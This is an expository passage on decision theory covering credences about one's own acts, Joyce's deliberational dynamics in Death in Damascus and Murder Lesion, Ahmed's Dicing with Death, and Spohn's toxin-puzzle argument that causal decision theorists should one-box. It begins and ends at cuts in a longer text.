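Rabinowicz rejects the second step. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but had better not accelerate if they might not change lanes. Similarly, an agent can be willing to bet on A and do A together, yet be unwilling to bet on A considered by itself. Levi answers that in his example the bet and the act form a single option, and an agent can't doubt that it will carry out whichever option it chooses. To consider the bet by itself, the agent would have to stop deliberating about A.

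Hájek objects that a rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally. Even if it is certain, it may need time to work out which option is best, and until then, as far as it knows, it might choose any of them. He also questions the inference from "I certainly won't" to "I can't". A diner who is certain that she will order the red wine can still order the white. Levi's conclusion follows only if an option's availability depends on what the agent believes it might do, and few people who don't already accept his conclusion will grant that.

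### Joyce's reply

Joyce agrees with Spohn about part of this. "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning, and a credence in an act must not count for or against performing it. But he thinks that an agent needs such credences to understand how its choice comes about. As Liu and Price present it, his argument is roughly this:

1. An agent that regards A as under its control is certain that it will do A if it decides to, and won't if it decides not to.
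2. So all its evidence about whether it will do A is evidence about what it will decide.
3. Under the right conditions, a belief about one's own decision is self-fulfilling: having the belief makes it true.
4. A self-fulfilling belief creates evidence in its own favour, so an agent may adopt it whatever the earlier evidence was.
5. So a deliberating agent is free to believe what it wants about its own act.

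Joyce takes the fourth step from the philosopher David Velleman, who calls this liberty "epistemic freedom". The agent uses it to become more confident that it will decide on A as A comes to look better than the alternatives, and when it is certain, it has decided. This would be wishful thinking with ordinary beliefs, but Joyce argues that here the growing confidence is itself evidence that the agent will decide on A.

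The third step holds only for some agents. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who tries to falsify any prediction of his behaviour that he sees, and suggests a variant in which Bob makes the predictions himself. If he then believed he was about to choose A, he would choose something else. In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and announce that they will use it to send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer predicts the walk without having decided on it, so being certain of what one will do doesn't amount to having decided to do it. This doesn't refute Joyce, because he restricts the freedom to acts that the agent sees as depending entirely on its present decision.

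### Jeffrey's late view of Newcomb problems

Jeffrey tried for years to reconcile EDT with two-boxing, and eventually argued that Newcomb problems are not decisions. Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, summarizes Jeffrey's reasoning. Someone facing such a problem has extensive evidence that acts and states are correlated. According to Jeffrey, because of this evidence they can't see their choice as a cause of what happens, and so can't see it as free. If this is right, a Newcomb problem can't be a counterexample to a decision theory.

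Joyce answers that the agent's beliefs about what it is about to do are so closely tied to the immediate causes of the act that the agent can create evidence that outweighs the old correlations. Suppose 95% of people like the agent have taken one box. The agent can still decide to take both, and it will then have excellent evidence that it is going to, so it can regard the choice as its own.

Newcomb's problem counts against evidential decision theory (EDT) only if taking both boxes remains evidence that the million is absent. The freedom Joyce attributes to agents concerns how likely they think each of their possible acts is, and it need not change what each act is evidence for. If the evidence remains, EDT recommends taking only one box in a genuine decision, which two-boxers regard as a mistake. One-boxers can accept everything Joyce says about freedom and still deny that it is a mistake.

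Levi also denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem, but for a different reason. People often describe the predictor's accuracy by saying how likely the agent is to take one box, given that the predictor expected it. But EDT needs the probability of the prediction given the act. To calculate that, the agent must have an unconditional credence in the prediction, which together with the predictor's accuracy fixes its credence in the act. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the predictor expected one-boxing, and that 90% of predictions of either kind come true, its credence in one-boxing must be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The difficulty disappears if we state the predictor's accuracy conditional on the act and treat those credences as basic. But if the agent believes the 90% figure both conditional on the prediction and conditional on the act, equations that Rabinowicz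 gives imply that it must think itself exactly 50% likely to take one box.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price think that Joyce and his opponents mostly agree. For Ramsey, a belief ought to fit the evidence, and an intention is a different kind of state. On his view, an agent first forms an intention and then, on that basis, believes that it will act. Joyce counts the intention itself as partly a belief. Both sides hold that an agent doesn't find out what it will do now by studying its own past behavior. Joyce calls this the evidential autonomy thesis, which says that a free agent "need not" fit its beliefs about its present act to the evidence it had beforehand.

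Liu and Price think "need not" is too weak. They draw on Richard Moran's observation that someone who is asked "Do you believe it's raining?" normally thinks about the weather, not about their own mind. In the same way, someone who wonders "What am I going to do now?" normally thinks about what there is reason to do. So an agent that deliberates has already set aside the evidence about its habits. This also explains what is wrong with "I will probably do A, so I should". The agent needs its reasons for acting to form a view of what it will do, so that view can't be one of those reasons.

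They add that the answer depends on what we count as the agent. Imagine that Siri, the phone assistant, predicts its owner's choices from years of purchases and restaurant bookings. The owner may have no credence about the present choice, but the owner and Siri together have one. An AI agent could contain such a predictor.

### An agent that has almost made up its mind

An agent facing the 90% predictor might have almost decided to take both boxes. Joyce can describe its state as a credence of 0.95 that it will take both. Its credence that the opaque box contains the million is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, so one-boxing has a causal expected utility of 140,000 and two-boxing 141,000. If the agent then hears a good argument for one-boxing and its credence that it will take both falls to 0.5, the two values rise to 500,000 and 501,000.

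Spohn's 1977 principle excludes the agent's 0.95 credence about its own choice. If taking one box is evidence of the million, the principle also excludes the 0.14 credence in the million. This doesn't affect the recommendation, which doesn't depend on that credence. But the model can't represent the difference between being nearly decided and being torn. Spohn could say that this difference is relevant to psychology but not to a theory of which act is best.

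Suppose the agent remembers backing out at the last minute in half of all similar choices. If it is making its final choice now, Joyce allows it to ignore this record. If it expects to reconsider in an hour, it should take the record into account, because its act will result from a later deliberation, to which evidential autonomy doesn't apply. Levi would also let it assign a probability to that later choice. He and Joyce disagree only about the choice the agent is making now.

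If agents can't have credences about their own choices while deliberating, as Spohn and Levi hold, they must lack some other credences too. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, he can't have a credence that she will worry. Similarly, a player in the prisoner's dilemma can't have a credence about what its exact copy will do. These credences vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends, and the standard rule for revising credences on evidence accounts for neither change. The view also conflicts with some results in game theory, which assume that all players begin with the same probabilities for every combination of acts, including their own. Levi welcomes the conflict as a reason to doubt those results. Rabinowicz thinks that most of game theory could manage without credences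 in one's own acts, though he is unsure about the results that rely on shared probabilities.

Someone who sides with Joyce has to explain what a credence in one's own act measures, since bets don't reveal it, and why it may depart from past evidence when other credences may not. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), Joyce says that these credences are predictions during deliberation, but that once deliberation has settled they show how strongly the agent is motivated towards each act. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn himself later built models that include the decision as a variable with its own causes.

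The strongest reason to allow probabilities for acts is that some accounts of deliberation can't be stated without them. In the model that Joyce adopts from Skyrms, deliberation proceeds in steps. At each step the agent becomes more likely to perform the acts that look better than its present mixture of inclinations, and less likely to perform those that look worse. The probabilities of the acts define that mixture, and each step changes them. Liu and Price note that a follower of Ramsey could allow such probabilities between steps, as beliefs based on the agent's half-formed intentions. In Newcomb's problem, every step makes the agent more likely to take both boxes. The steps matter more when an agent's leaning towards an act is evidence that the act would turn out badly, because the act that looks best at the start may look worse as the agent becomes more confident of choosing it.

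## Choices that undermine themselves, and Joyce's account of deliberation

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper illustrated this kind of choice with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) traces versions of the story back to the ninth century.

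To turn the story into a decision problem, suppose Death's appointment book names a city. The man dies if he is in that city tomorrow, and otherwise he survives. Death wrote the entry weeks ago, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man would be. The man knows all this.

Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let x be the man's credence that the book names Aleppo. Then

- U(go to Aleppo) = 10 × (1 − x)
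- U(stay in Damascus) = 10 × x

If he thinks that the book probably names Damascus, CDT recommends going to Aleppo. But as he becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo, he gains evidence that Death predicted this. His credence x rises above one half, and Damascus looks better. If he then leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better again. CDT's recommendation here depends on a credence that moves whenever the man changes his mind, whereas in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent's credence that the million is there.

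An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent supposes they have chosen it. Jeffrey used this test in one of his attempts to reconcile EDT with two-boxing, asking agents to choose using the values they expect to have once they have decided. Under CDT, only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, because even an agent certain of taking one box can see that taking both would yield a thousand dollars more. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable. The test also applies to policies, and some learning agents can settle only on ratifiable ones.

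The case is less of a problem for EDT. The two cities are equally bad by its measure, so any small difference between them decides the choice. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) uses a version in which the journey to Aleppo reduces utility by 1. If Death is right 99% of the time, the news value of staying is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the news value of fleeing is 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9, so EDT recommends staying. This reduction doesn't remove the instability in CDT, because a man who was certain he would stay would still think he had a much better chance in Aleppo.

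### Murder Lesion

Gibbard and Harper thought the instability was a peculiarity of the case, not a fault in CDT. In 2007 Andy Egan argued that cases like this refute the theory. In his Murder Lesion problem, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. If she shoots and hits him, things will go very well for her. If she misses, he will find out and things will go very badly. If she doesn't shoot, her life will remain tolerable. Mary is a trained shot, but a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and a shaking hand when the person fires. Most people who shoot have the lesion and miss. Mary is fairly confident that she won't shoot, and therefore that she doesn't have the lesion.

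Joyce gives the outcomes these utilities, on the simplifying assumption that Mary misses if and only if she has the lesion:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

If Mary's credence in the lesion is L, then U(shoot) = −30 × L + 10 × (1 − L) = 10 − 40L. Refraining has utility 0. The acts have equal utility when L is 1/4, and shooting is better when L is lower.

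Suppose, for illustration, that her credence in the lesion is 0.8 conditional on shooting and 0.1 conditional on refraining. If s is her credence that she will shoot, then

L = 0.8 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.7s.

When s is 0.05, L is 0.135, and shooting is worth 4.6. CDT seems to tell her to shoot. Egan's argument is then:

1. CDT tells Mary to shoot.
2. If Mary decides to shoot, she should expect that shooting will cause the worse outcome.
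3. It is irrational to choose an act that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.
4. So CDT recommends an irrational act.

Once Mary is certain that she will shoot, L is 0.8 and shooting is worth −22, so the second premise looks right. But refraining isn't ratifiable either, because if Mary is certain that she will refrain, L is 0.1 and shooting is worth 6. Egan still reports a clear intuition, which others share, that she should refrain.

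### Joyce's step-by-step deliberation

Joyce replied in 2012 that Egan makes Mary commit herself before she has used all her information about what her acts would cause. When an agent can get relevant information for free, Joyce thinks it must do so before choosing. Mary can get some just by noticing which act currently looks better to her. Her deliberation should go like this:

1. She calculates the causal expected utility of each act from her present credences.
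2. She treats the result as evidence about what she will do. If shooting looks better, she becomes more confident that she will shoot.
3. She revises her credence in the lesion to match, using L = 0.1 + 0.7s. The conditional credences of 0.8 and 0.1 stay the same.
4. She calculates the utilities again, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

The second step needs credences about one's own acts, which Spohn and Levi reject. In symbols, if A and B are the two acts and m is greater than n, the step requires that

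Cr(A | U(A) = m and U(B) = n) > Cr(A), provided Cr(A) is below 1.

Mary shouldn't immediately become certain that she will shoot, because her present utilities are only an estimate of what she will think when she has finished deliberating. Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius both require an agent to do what Skyrms calls seeking the good, which means becoming more confident that it will perform an act only if that act looks better than its present mixture of inclinations.

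Many rules satisfy this condition. A simple one for Mary is to add a hundredth of the difference between the two utilities to her credence in shooting. Since refraining is worth 0, this means that

new s = s + U(shoot) / 100.

Starting from 0.05, her credences develop as follows:

| Step | Credence in shooting | Credence in the lesion | U(shoot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.050 | 0.135 | 4.60 |
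| 1 | 0.096 | 0.167 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.190 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.207 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 0.208 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Limit | 0.214 | 0.250 | 0 |

The limit is a deliberational equilibrium, a state of belief at which further deliberation changes nothing. We can also find it directly. The acts tie when L is 1/4, and 0.1 + 0.7s = 1/4 gives s = 3/14, or about 0.214. At this point the two acts look equally good to Mary, but she still thinks she is much more likely to refrain. In the original Death in Damascus, which is symmetrical, the man ends with a credence of one half in going to each city.

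Whether Mary's credence settles depends on the size of her steps. If she adds a twentieth of the difference, her credence in shooting goes from 0.05 to 0.28, 0.188 and 0.225, overshooting the equilibrium by less each time. If she adds a fourteenth, it alternates between 0.05 and about 0.379 forever. Armendt notes that deliberation in Death in Damascus is certain to reach equilibrium if it is continuous. If it proceeds in separate steps, the agent may need to make smaller adjustments as deliberation goes on.

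Joyce can now reject Egan's first premise. CDT doesn't recommend that Mary shoot, because it recommends whatever looks best at equilibrium. At that point, she no longer expects shooting to turn out better or worse than refraining.

### Picking, mixing or stopping early

At equilibrium, Joyce allows Mary either to shoot or to refrain. She has no reason to prefer one act, so she may break the tie arbitrarily, which Joyce calls picking. Whatever she picks, she will wish she had done the other. If she shoots, she will conclude that she probably has the lesion, and if she refrains, that she would probably have hit Alfred. Joyce thinks a rational agent can do something it knows it will regret, provided that the act maximizes causal expected utility given all the evidence available when it chooses.

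Arntzenius disagrees about regret. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, explains that Arntzenius follows Piaf's maxim, that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. To satisfy it, Mary must make a mixed decision, which assigns a probability to each act. She would decide to shoot with probability 3/14 and refrain with probability 11/14. Immediately after she decides this, her credence in shooting is 3/14, both acts still look equally good to her, and she has no reason to change her mind. Arntzenius also thinks that an ideally rational person would always be at equilibrium, and regards the step-by-step model as only a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists.

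Plommer argues that this solution often depends on a mistake in calculating the value of the mixed decision, and illustrates the mistake with a bet. You are about to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. You can bet $100 at even odds that Tim is a cat, or that he is a dog, and either bet would be fair. A friend instead proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. If you average the values of the two fair bets, this arrangement seems fair too, but you are certain to lose.

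The same thing can happen to Mary. At equilibrium each act is worth 0, so the average is also 0. But if shooting is still a sign of the lesion when it results from her mixed decision, the decision is worth 3/14 × (−22) + 11/14 × 0, or about −4.7. She would do better to refrain. The problem disappears if she uses a coin or some other device whose result has nothing to do with the lesion. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which doesn't need mixed decisions.

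Armendt defends CDT without requiring Mary to reach equilibrium. At every moment, CDT recommends the act with the highest expected utility given her current credences. It is right to recommend shooting while she thinks she lacks the lesion, and refraining if she comes to think she has it. According to Armendt, Egan takes the advice that was right for Mary's initial beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed.

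This has the advantage of allowing for limits on deliberation, since someone with little time may have to act before reaching equilibrium. Joyce would agree that stopping early can be rational when further thinking takes too much time or effort, so the practical difference is small. Armendt offers a shortcut that all three accounts can accept. Once an agent recognizes that its deliberation will end in a tie, it can "just pick" without calculating exactly where the tie occurs.

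The shortcut needs more care when there are more than two options, because some acts may tie at equilibrium while others look worse. The agent may then pick only among the tied acts. If Mary could also insult Alfred, for example, and this was certain to be worth −1, deliberation would rule it out and leave her with the original two options. Armendt credits the restriction to tied acts both to Joyce's 2012 paper and to a 2018 paper in which Joyce discusses Newcomb problems and what he calls pseudo-Newcomb problems.

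### Is the final pick too arbitrary?

People who share Egan's intuition will still object that Joyce permits Mary to shoot. Armendt suspects that the intuition comes from stopping deliberation at an arbitrary point. We begin by thinking that Mary would hit, then notice that her willingness to shoot suggests that she has the lesion, and conclude that she should refrain. If we went one step further, we would notice that her willingness to refrain suggests that she would hit after all. Joyce suggests that Egan's framing of the case and people's strong dislike of losses may also influence their judgment.

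An evidentialist can defend the intuition without stopping deliberation halfway, by pointing out that people like Mary who shoot end up with −22 on average, while those who refrain get 0. The argument from the one-boxers' wealth has the same form, and causal decision theorists can give the same reply. Most of the people who shot already had the lesion, and they would still have had it if they had refrained.

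*Intentions and instability*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, also defends CDT, arguing that Egan's objection fails if we take an agent's options to be intentions. On this view, Mary would be choosing whether to intend to shoot.

Picking also raises a difficulty when time passes before the act. If Mary picks shooting a minute before she pulls the trigger, she then has new and free information about what she will do, and Joyce's own requirement seems to tell her to start deliberating again. He could avoid this by treating the pick as the start of the act, with no time left to reconsider. But the account would then apply less well to plans an agent makes in advance.

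### Dicing with Death

In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant to Death in Damascus. For a small fee d, the merchant will toss a fair coin to decide where the man goes. Death can predict whether the man will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. If the man chooses a city himself, he will almost certainly die, whereas the coin gives him an even chance of surviving. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously pay.

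CDT never recommends paying for the coin. The coin is worth 5 − d whatever the man believes, because it gives him an even chance of avoiding whichever city the book names. The two cities are worth 10 × (1 − x) and 10 × x, which add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, which is better than the coin. At Joyce's equilibrium each city is worth exactly 5, so both are better than the coin.

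In a 2017 blog post, *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that everything depends on what Death can predict. At equilibrium something must break the tie between the cities, and to the man its result will look random. In the words of William Harper, the agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". If Death can't predict the tie-break, the man gets his even chance without paying. Schwarz compares the average results of remaining undecided, as CDT seems to require, with those of following EDT:

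| What Death can predict | Remaining undecided | Following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Following CDT gives the better result in the first two rows. Ahmed's argument depends on the third row, in which Death can predict how the man will break a tie but not how a coin will land.

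Schwarz argues that the man shouldn't remain undecided either. He knows his indecision will lead to his death, so all three options look better than staying undecided. But if he leans towards either city, the other looks better. If he is certain he will toss the coin, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would rather go straight to one of them and save the fee. No choice and no state of indecision is an equilibrium. Schwarz admits that this is awkward for CDT, and suggests that CDT may give no recommendation here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among states that aren't equilibria. By one natural measure, deciding to toss the coin would be the best of these states.

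He also tries to weaken the intuition that the man should pay. Suppose the merchant's fee is both of the man's arms. EDT still recommends paying if survival without arms is valuable enough. But a man who was sure he would pay would think he could walk to Aleppo instead, keep his arms, and have the same chance of surviving.

Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, questions whether the third row is coherent. Death might predict the man by simulating his deliberation, but the simulation would stop at the equilibrium, where neither city is better. Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's movements and then dives, the kicker should use the gadget. If the goalkeeper chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then shuts his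 eyes, Lu thinks the gadget can't help and would only leave the scar. Lu thinks the man's situation is like the second kick, because Death has already written the appointment.

Evidentialists will probably want to use the gadget for both kicks, since using it is associated with a much better scoring record either way. The argument about simulation also overlooks that a simulation can predict the final act if it copies whatever breaks the tie as well as the deliberation. A deterministic program that breaks ties by a fixed rule would be predictable in this way, and it could still have access to a physical source of randomness that nobody could predict. Ahmed's combination of abilities isn't strange for such an agent.

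*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, treats Ahmed's case as a counterexample even to Joyce's extended version of CDT. It argues that CDT's account of what depends on the agent's choice is incomplete, and uses this to motivate functional decision theory.

### Where deliberation starts

Critics can also ask why what an agent happens to believe about its act at the beginning should matter. If Mary can deliberate for long enough in Murder Lesion, her initial belief doesn't matter. With the rule in the table, her credence that she will shoot ends at 3/14 even if it begins at 0.9.

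Her starting point does matter if she has to stop early. If she starts at 0.05, shooting looks better at every step until the tie, whereas if she starts at 0.9, refraining does. Armendt accepts that two people in the same situation may do different things because their credences differ when they act. He cites Skyrms's remark that, without special knowledge, an agent that runs out of time has no reason to think its present estimate will lead to a worse choice rather than a better one.

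The man's starting credence matters more when leaning towards an act makes it look better. Suppose a perfectly reliable predictor wants to help him, and has left a prize worth 10 in Aleppo if it expected him to go there, or a prize worth 4 in Damascus if it expected him to stay. If his credence that he will go to Aleppo is a, going has an expected value of 10a and staying has an expected value of 4 × (1 − a). These are equal when a is 2/7. If he starts above 2/7, he becomes certain that he will go to Aleppo and gets 10, but if he starts below it, he becomes certain that he will stay in Damascus and gets 4.

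A causal decision theorist can say that a man convinced that the prize is in Damascus would be foolish to look for it in Aleppo. But this reply is uncomfortable for Joyce, who thinks that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their present acts. If the man could just as well have started by believing that he would go to Aleppo, it seems strange that rational deliberation should leave him with the smaller prize. EDT recommends Aleppo whichever belief he starts with.

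In problems with more than two options, deliberation may have no stable equilibrium to reach. Armendt avoids some of this difficulty by not requiring equilibrium, but on his account the result still depends on where an agent starts deliberating and when it stops.

### Can deliberation reconcile the two theories?

An evidentialist can also deliberate step by step, becoming more confident of whichever act has the higher news value. In Newcomb's problem, that act is one-boxing as long as the agent's credence that the million is in the box is more than 0.001 higher conditional on taking one box than conditional on taking both. If this gap stays the same throughout deliberation, an agent who trusts the predictor will become certain that it will take one box. But Eells and Jeffrey thought the agent's act would become weaker evidence about whether the million is there as the agent learned about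 its own beliefs and desires.

Skyrms modelled this idea by letting the gap shrink to zero as the agent became certain of either act. An agent that starts undecided leans towards one box, which narrows the gap. When the gap reaches 0.001, the acts tie and deliberation stops. The agent is then almost sure it will take one box, but has what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that starts nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up certain of it.

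Huttegger argues that the agent shouldn't stop just because the acts tie. As long as its act is still evidence about the million, it may have more to learn from thinking about its own attitudes. In Huttegger's model, the gap between the agent's credences in the million conditional on each act shrinks as deliberation goes on, however sure the agent is of its act. Suppose the agent's credence in the million is 0.9 conditional on taking one box and 0.1 conditional on taking both, and that each round of thought halves the gap of 0.8. One-boxing still looks better after nine rounds, when the gap is about 0.0016, but two-boxing looks better after ten, when it is about 0.0008. From then on, the agent becomes increasingly confident that it will take both boxes. Huttegger shows that this happens whenever the agent starts out uncertain of its act.

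The gap closes completely only if the agent can discover everything about itself that the predictor used. Huttegger claims to have reconciled the two theories only for agents that act with integrity, by which he means that their choices depend only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule that they accept.

Khan replies that even for these agents the reconciliation fails in Death in Damascus. In the version where the journey lowers the man's utility by 1, let r and t be his credences that Death is in Aleppo, conditional on staying and on fleeing respectively. Then V(stay) = 10r and V(flee) = 9 − 10t, so the acts tie when r + t = 0.9. Deliberation may leave this sum unchanged, whereas in Newcomb's problem the tie depends on the difference between two conditional credences, which deliberation reduces to zero.

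Khan thinks the two credences most plausibly converge by each moving the same distance towards their average. If the man starts with r at 0.01 and t at 0.99, they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so he becomes certain that he will stay. If Death is worse at predicting people who flee, so that t starts at 0.85, the credences meet at 0.43. Staying is then worth 4.3 and fleeing 4.7, so he becomes certain that he will flee. On Joyce's account he would remain undecided in both cases, with a credence in fleeing of about 0.45 in the first and 0.52 in the second.

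Huttegger doesn't specify how the credences converge, so a defender could choose another path. But Khan shows that the evidentialist would then end at Joyce's equilibrium only if the two processes, learning about oneself and leaning towards an act, ran at exactly the right relative speeds. The disagreement is smaller if we compare only what the man does, since Joyce permits him to pick either city. So an evidentialist who ends up certain of staying does nothing that Joyce considers irrational but, unlike Joyce, thinks that fleeing would be a mistake.

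## Spohn's argument that causal decision theorists should one-box

Every version of CDT so far has recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 until he changed his mind in the early 2000s. Two-boxers usually explain one-boxers' greater wealth by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, a reply Spohn had come to find "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, because deciding early enough to do so can cause the million to be there, even though the act itself can't. He had already applied the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma in a 2003 paper on what he calls dependency equilibria.

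### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks his argument is clearest in a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The scientist will check your intention with a "cerebroscope", an imaginary brain scanner. The payment depends only on the scan, so you are free not to drink afterwards.

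You would gladly be ill for a few hours in return for $10,000. But by noon the scan will already have settled whether you get the money, so drinking will gain you nothing. You can foresee this at midnight, so it seems you can't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect pretending.

Suppose the illness is as bad for you as losing $500, and let c be your credence at noon that the scanner found the intention. Drinking is then worth 10,000c − 500 and not drinking is worth 10,000c. Not drinking is better by 500 whatever c is, just as two-boxing is better than one-boxing by 1,000.

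Spohn replies that the scientist asked for a decision before midnight, so this is the decision to evaluate. Suppose the scanner reads decisions correctly 95% of the time, and you will do at noon whatever you have decided by midnight. Then:

- Decide to drink: 0.95 × 10,000 − 500 = 9,000
- Decide not to drink: 0.05 × 10,000 = 500

So you should decide to drink, and at noon empty the glass without reconsidering. The decision comes before the scan and causes its result, so this doesn't require any influence on the past.

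### Models in which acts have no causes

Spohn turns this reasoning into a general theory by distinguishing two kinds of causal model. A basic decision model consists of:

- a causal graph whose variables are either acts, which the agent controls, or occurrences, which it doesn't control directly
- a probability for each combination of occurrences, given each course of action
- a utility for each complete course of events.

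No arrow in the graph points to an act. This follows from Spohn's 1977 principle that a decision model must not contain probabilities for acts. If an act had causes in the graph, the model would have to include the probability of the act given those causes.

We can make a basic model from an observer's causal graph by deleting every arrow that points to an act. Pearl calls this truncation, and it has the same effect as an intervention. To calculate the probability of a course of events, we multiply the probability of each occurrence given its direct causes, leaving out the probabilities of the acts. This method gave Cheryl the same probability of a migraine whether or not she ate a banana.

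In a basic model, anything that an act doesn't influence is also probabilistically independent of it. An agent can therefore maximize expected utility conditional on its act, as EDT recommends, and still make the choices that CDT recommends. The usual basic model of Newcomb's problem has arrows from the act and the prediction to the money, but none between the act and the prediction. The agent should therefore take both boxes.

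### Adding the decision to the graph

Spohn came to think that basic models are incomplete, because agents can often predict and explain their own acts. For example, someone can predict that they will brush their teeth tonight and explain this act by the beliefs and desires they expect to have at bedtime. Agents also follow strategies that make their acts depend on what they have learned, but their acts can depend in this way only on what they know at the time. Someone who has lost their glasses can't follow the strategy of looking in the fridge if the glasses are there and in the office if they are there, because they don't know where the glasses are. Spohn thinks that what an agent knows when it acts always includes its own view of its situation.

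A reflexive decision model therefore includes decisions as variables. The value of a decision variable is a whole decision situation, made up of the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to. The model has these rules:

- Each act has exactly one direct cause, which is a decision.
- Each decision directly causes at least one act, and may cause several.
- A decision may come long before the act, and may have other effects.
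- The agent is certain which decision situation it is in now.

Spohn says that his whole argument "stands and falls" with the possibility that a decision has effects besides the action itself. The cerebroscope is imaginary, but people's faces and gestures often reveal their intentions before they act.

A reflexive model does contain probabilities for acts, because it describes how decisions cause them, but Spohn still thinks these probabilities don't help the agent choose. To work out what to do now, the agent removes its present decision from the graph and uses the basic model that remains. This also avoids a circularity. The agent's present situation is one of the values of the decision variable, so a reflexive model that completely described that situation would have to contain itself. Spohn instead identifies the situation with the basic model.

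### The arrow that remains

The argument depends on what happens to the graph when we remove the decision. In the barometer example, air pressure influences both the mercury and the storm. If we leave air pressure out of the graph, the mercury and the storm are still correlated, but nothing in the graph explains why. Spohn's general rule is to add an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one, here from "mercury" to "storm". The new arrow represents a correlation due to something outside the graph, not an effect of the mercury on the storm.

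In the toxin puzzle, arrows run from the decision to the scan and to the drinking. The scan comes first, so the general rule would replace the decision with an arrow from the scan to the drinking. Truncation would then delete this arrow because it points to an act, and not drinking would be the best option in the remaining model.

Spohn therefore changes the rule for decisions. When we remove a decision from the model, the new arrow must run from the act to the decision's other effect, even if that effect happened before the act. Truncation then leaves this arrow in place, and drinking is the rational choice in the model. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow". It points backwards in time but means only that the decision caused both the drinking and the scan result.

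Spohn changes the rule because he thinks the order of the two effects shouldn't matter. Suppose the scientist recorded your brain activity at midnight but analysed the recording the next evening. Under the general rule, the arrow would then run from the drinking to the result, and truncation would leave it in place. The decision would still be a common cause of both, so Spohn thinks we should treat the two cases alike.

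A two-boxer can agree that we should treat them alike and conclude that we should remove both arrows. Forcing you to drink the toxin wouldn't change what the scientist found, whether the analysis came before or after you drank. In Pearl's terms, an intervention on the drinking cuts the arrow from the decision to the drinking and leaves the scan as it was. So a version of CDT that evaluates acts by such interventions recommends not drinking, even if we accept Spohn's graph. His rule makes more sense if the agent is really choosing its decision rather than the drinking, because the decision does influence the scan.

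### Eells's graph and Spohn's graph

In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction are correlated although neither causes the other, so Spohn and Eells both look for a common cause. Eells supposes that it is some unidentified factor, perhaps a personality trait. In his graph, arrows run from this factor to the prediction and the decision, and from the decision to the act. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause. In his graph, arrows run from the decision to both the prediction and the act. In both graphs, the act and the prediction determine how much money the agent gets.

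Suppose that half of all people have the factor in Eells's graph. Those who have it decide to take one box 90% of the time, and the others 10% of the time. The predictor can tell who has the factor and expects only them to take one box, so it is right 90% of the time. If we remove the decision from the graph, an arrow runs from the factor to the act, and truncation deletes that arrow. The agent's credence that the million is there is then 0.5 whether the agent takes one box or two.

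Suppose the predictor detects the decision itself and gets it right 90% of the time. If we remove the decision from Spohn's graph, the shadow arrow runs from the act to the prediction. The agent's credence that the opaque box contains the million is then 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing.

| | Eells's graph | Spohn's graph |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor detects | A factor that influences the decision | The decision |
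| Value of taking one box | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| Value of taking both boxes | 501,000 | 101,000 |

The 0.5 on Eells's graph may change once the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, but two-boxing remains better by 1,000. Under either graph, an observer would see 90% of one-boxers find the million and 90% of two-boxers find an empty box. To know which graph applies, the agent needs to know how the predictor works and when the decision happened.

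### Three stories about smoking

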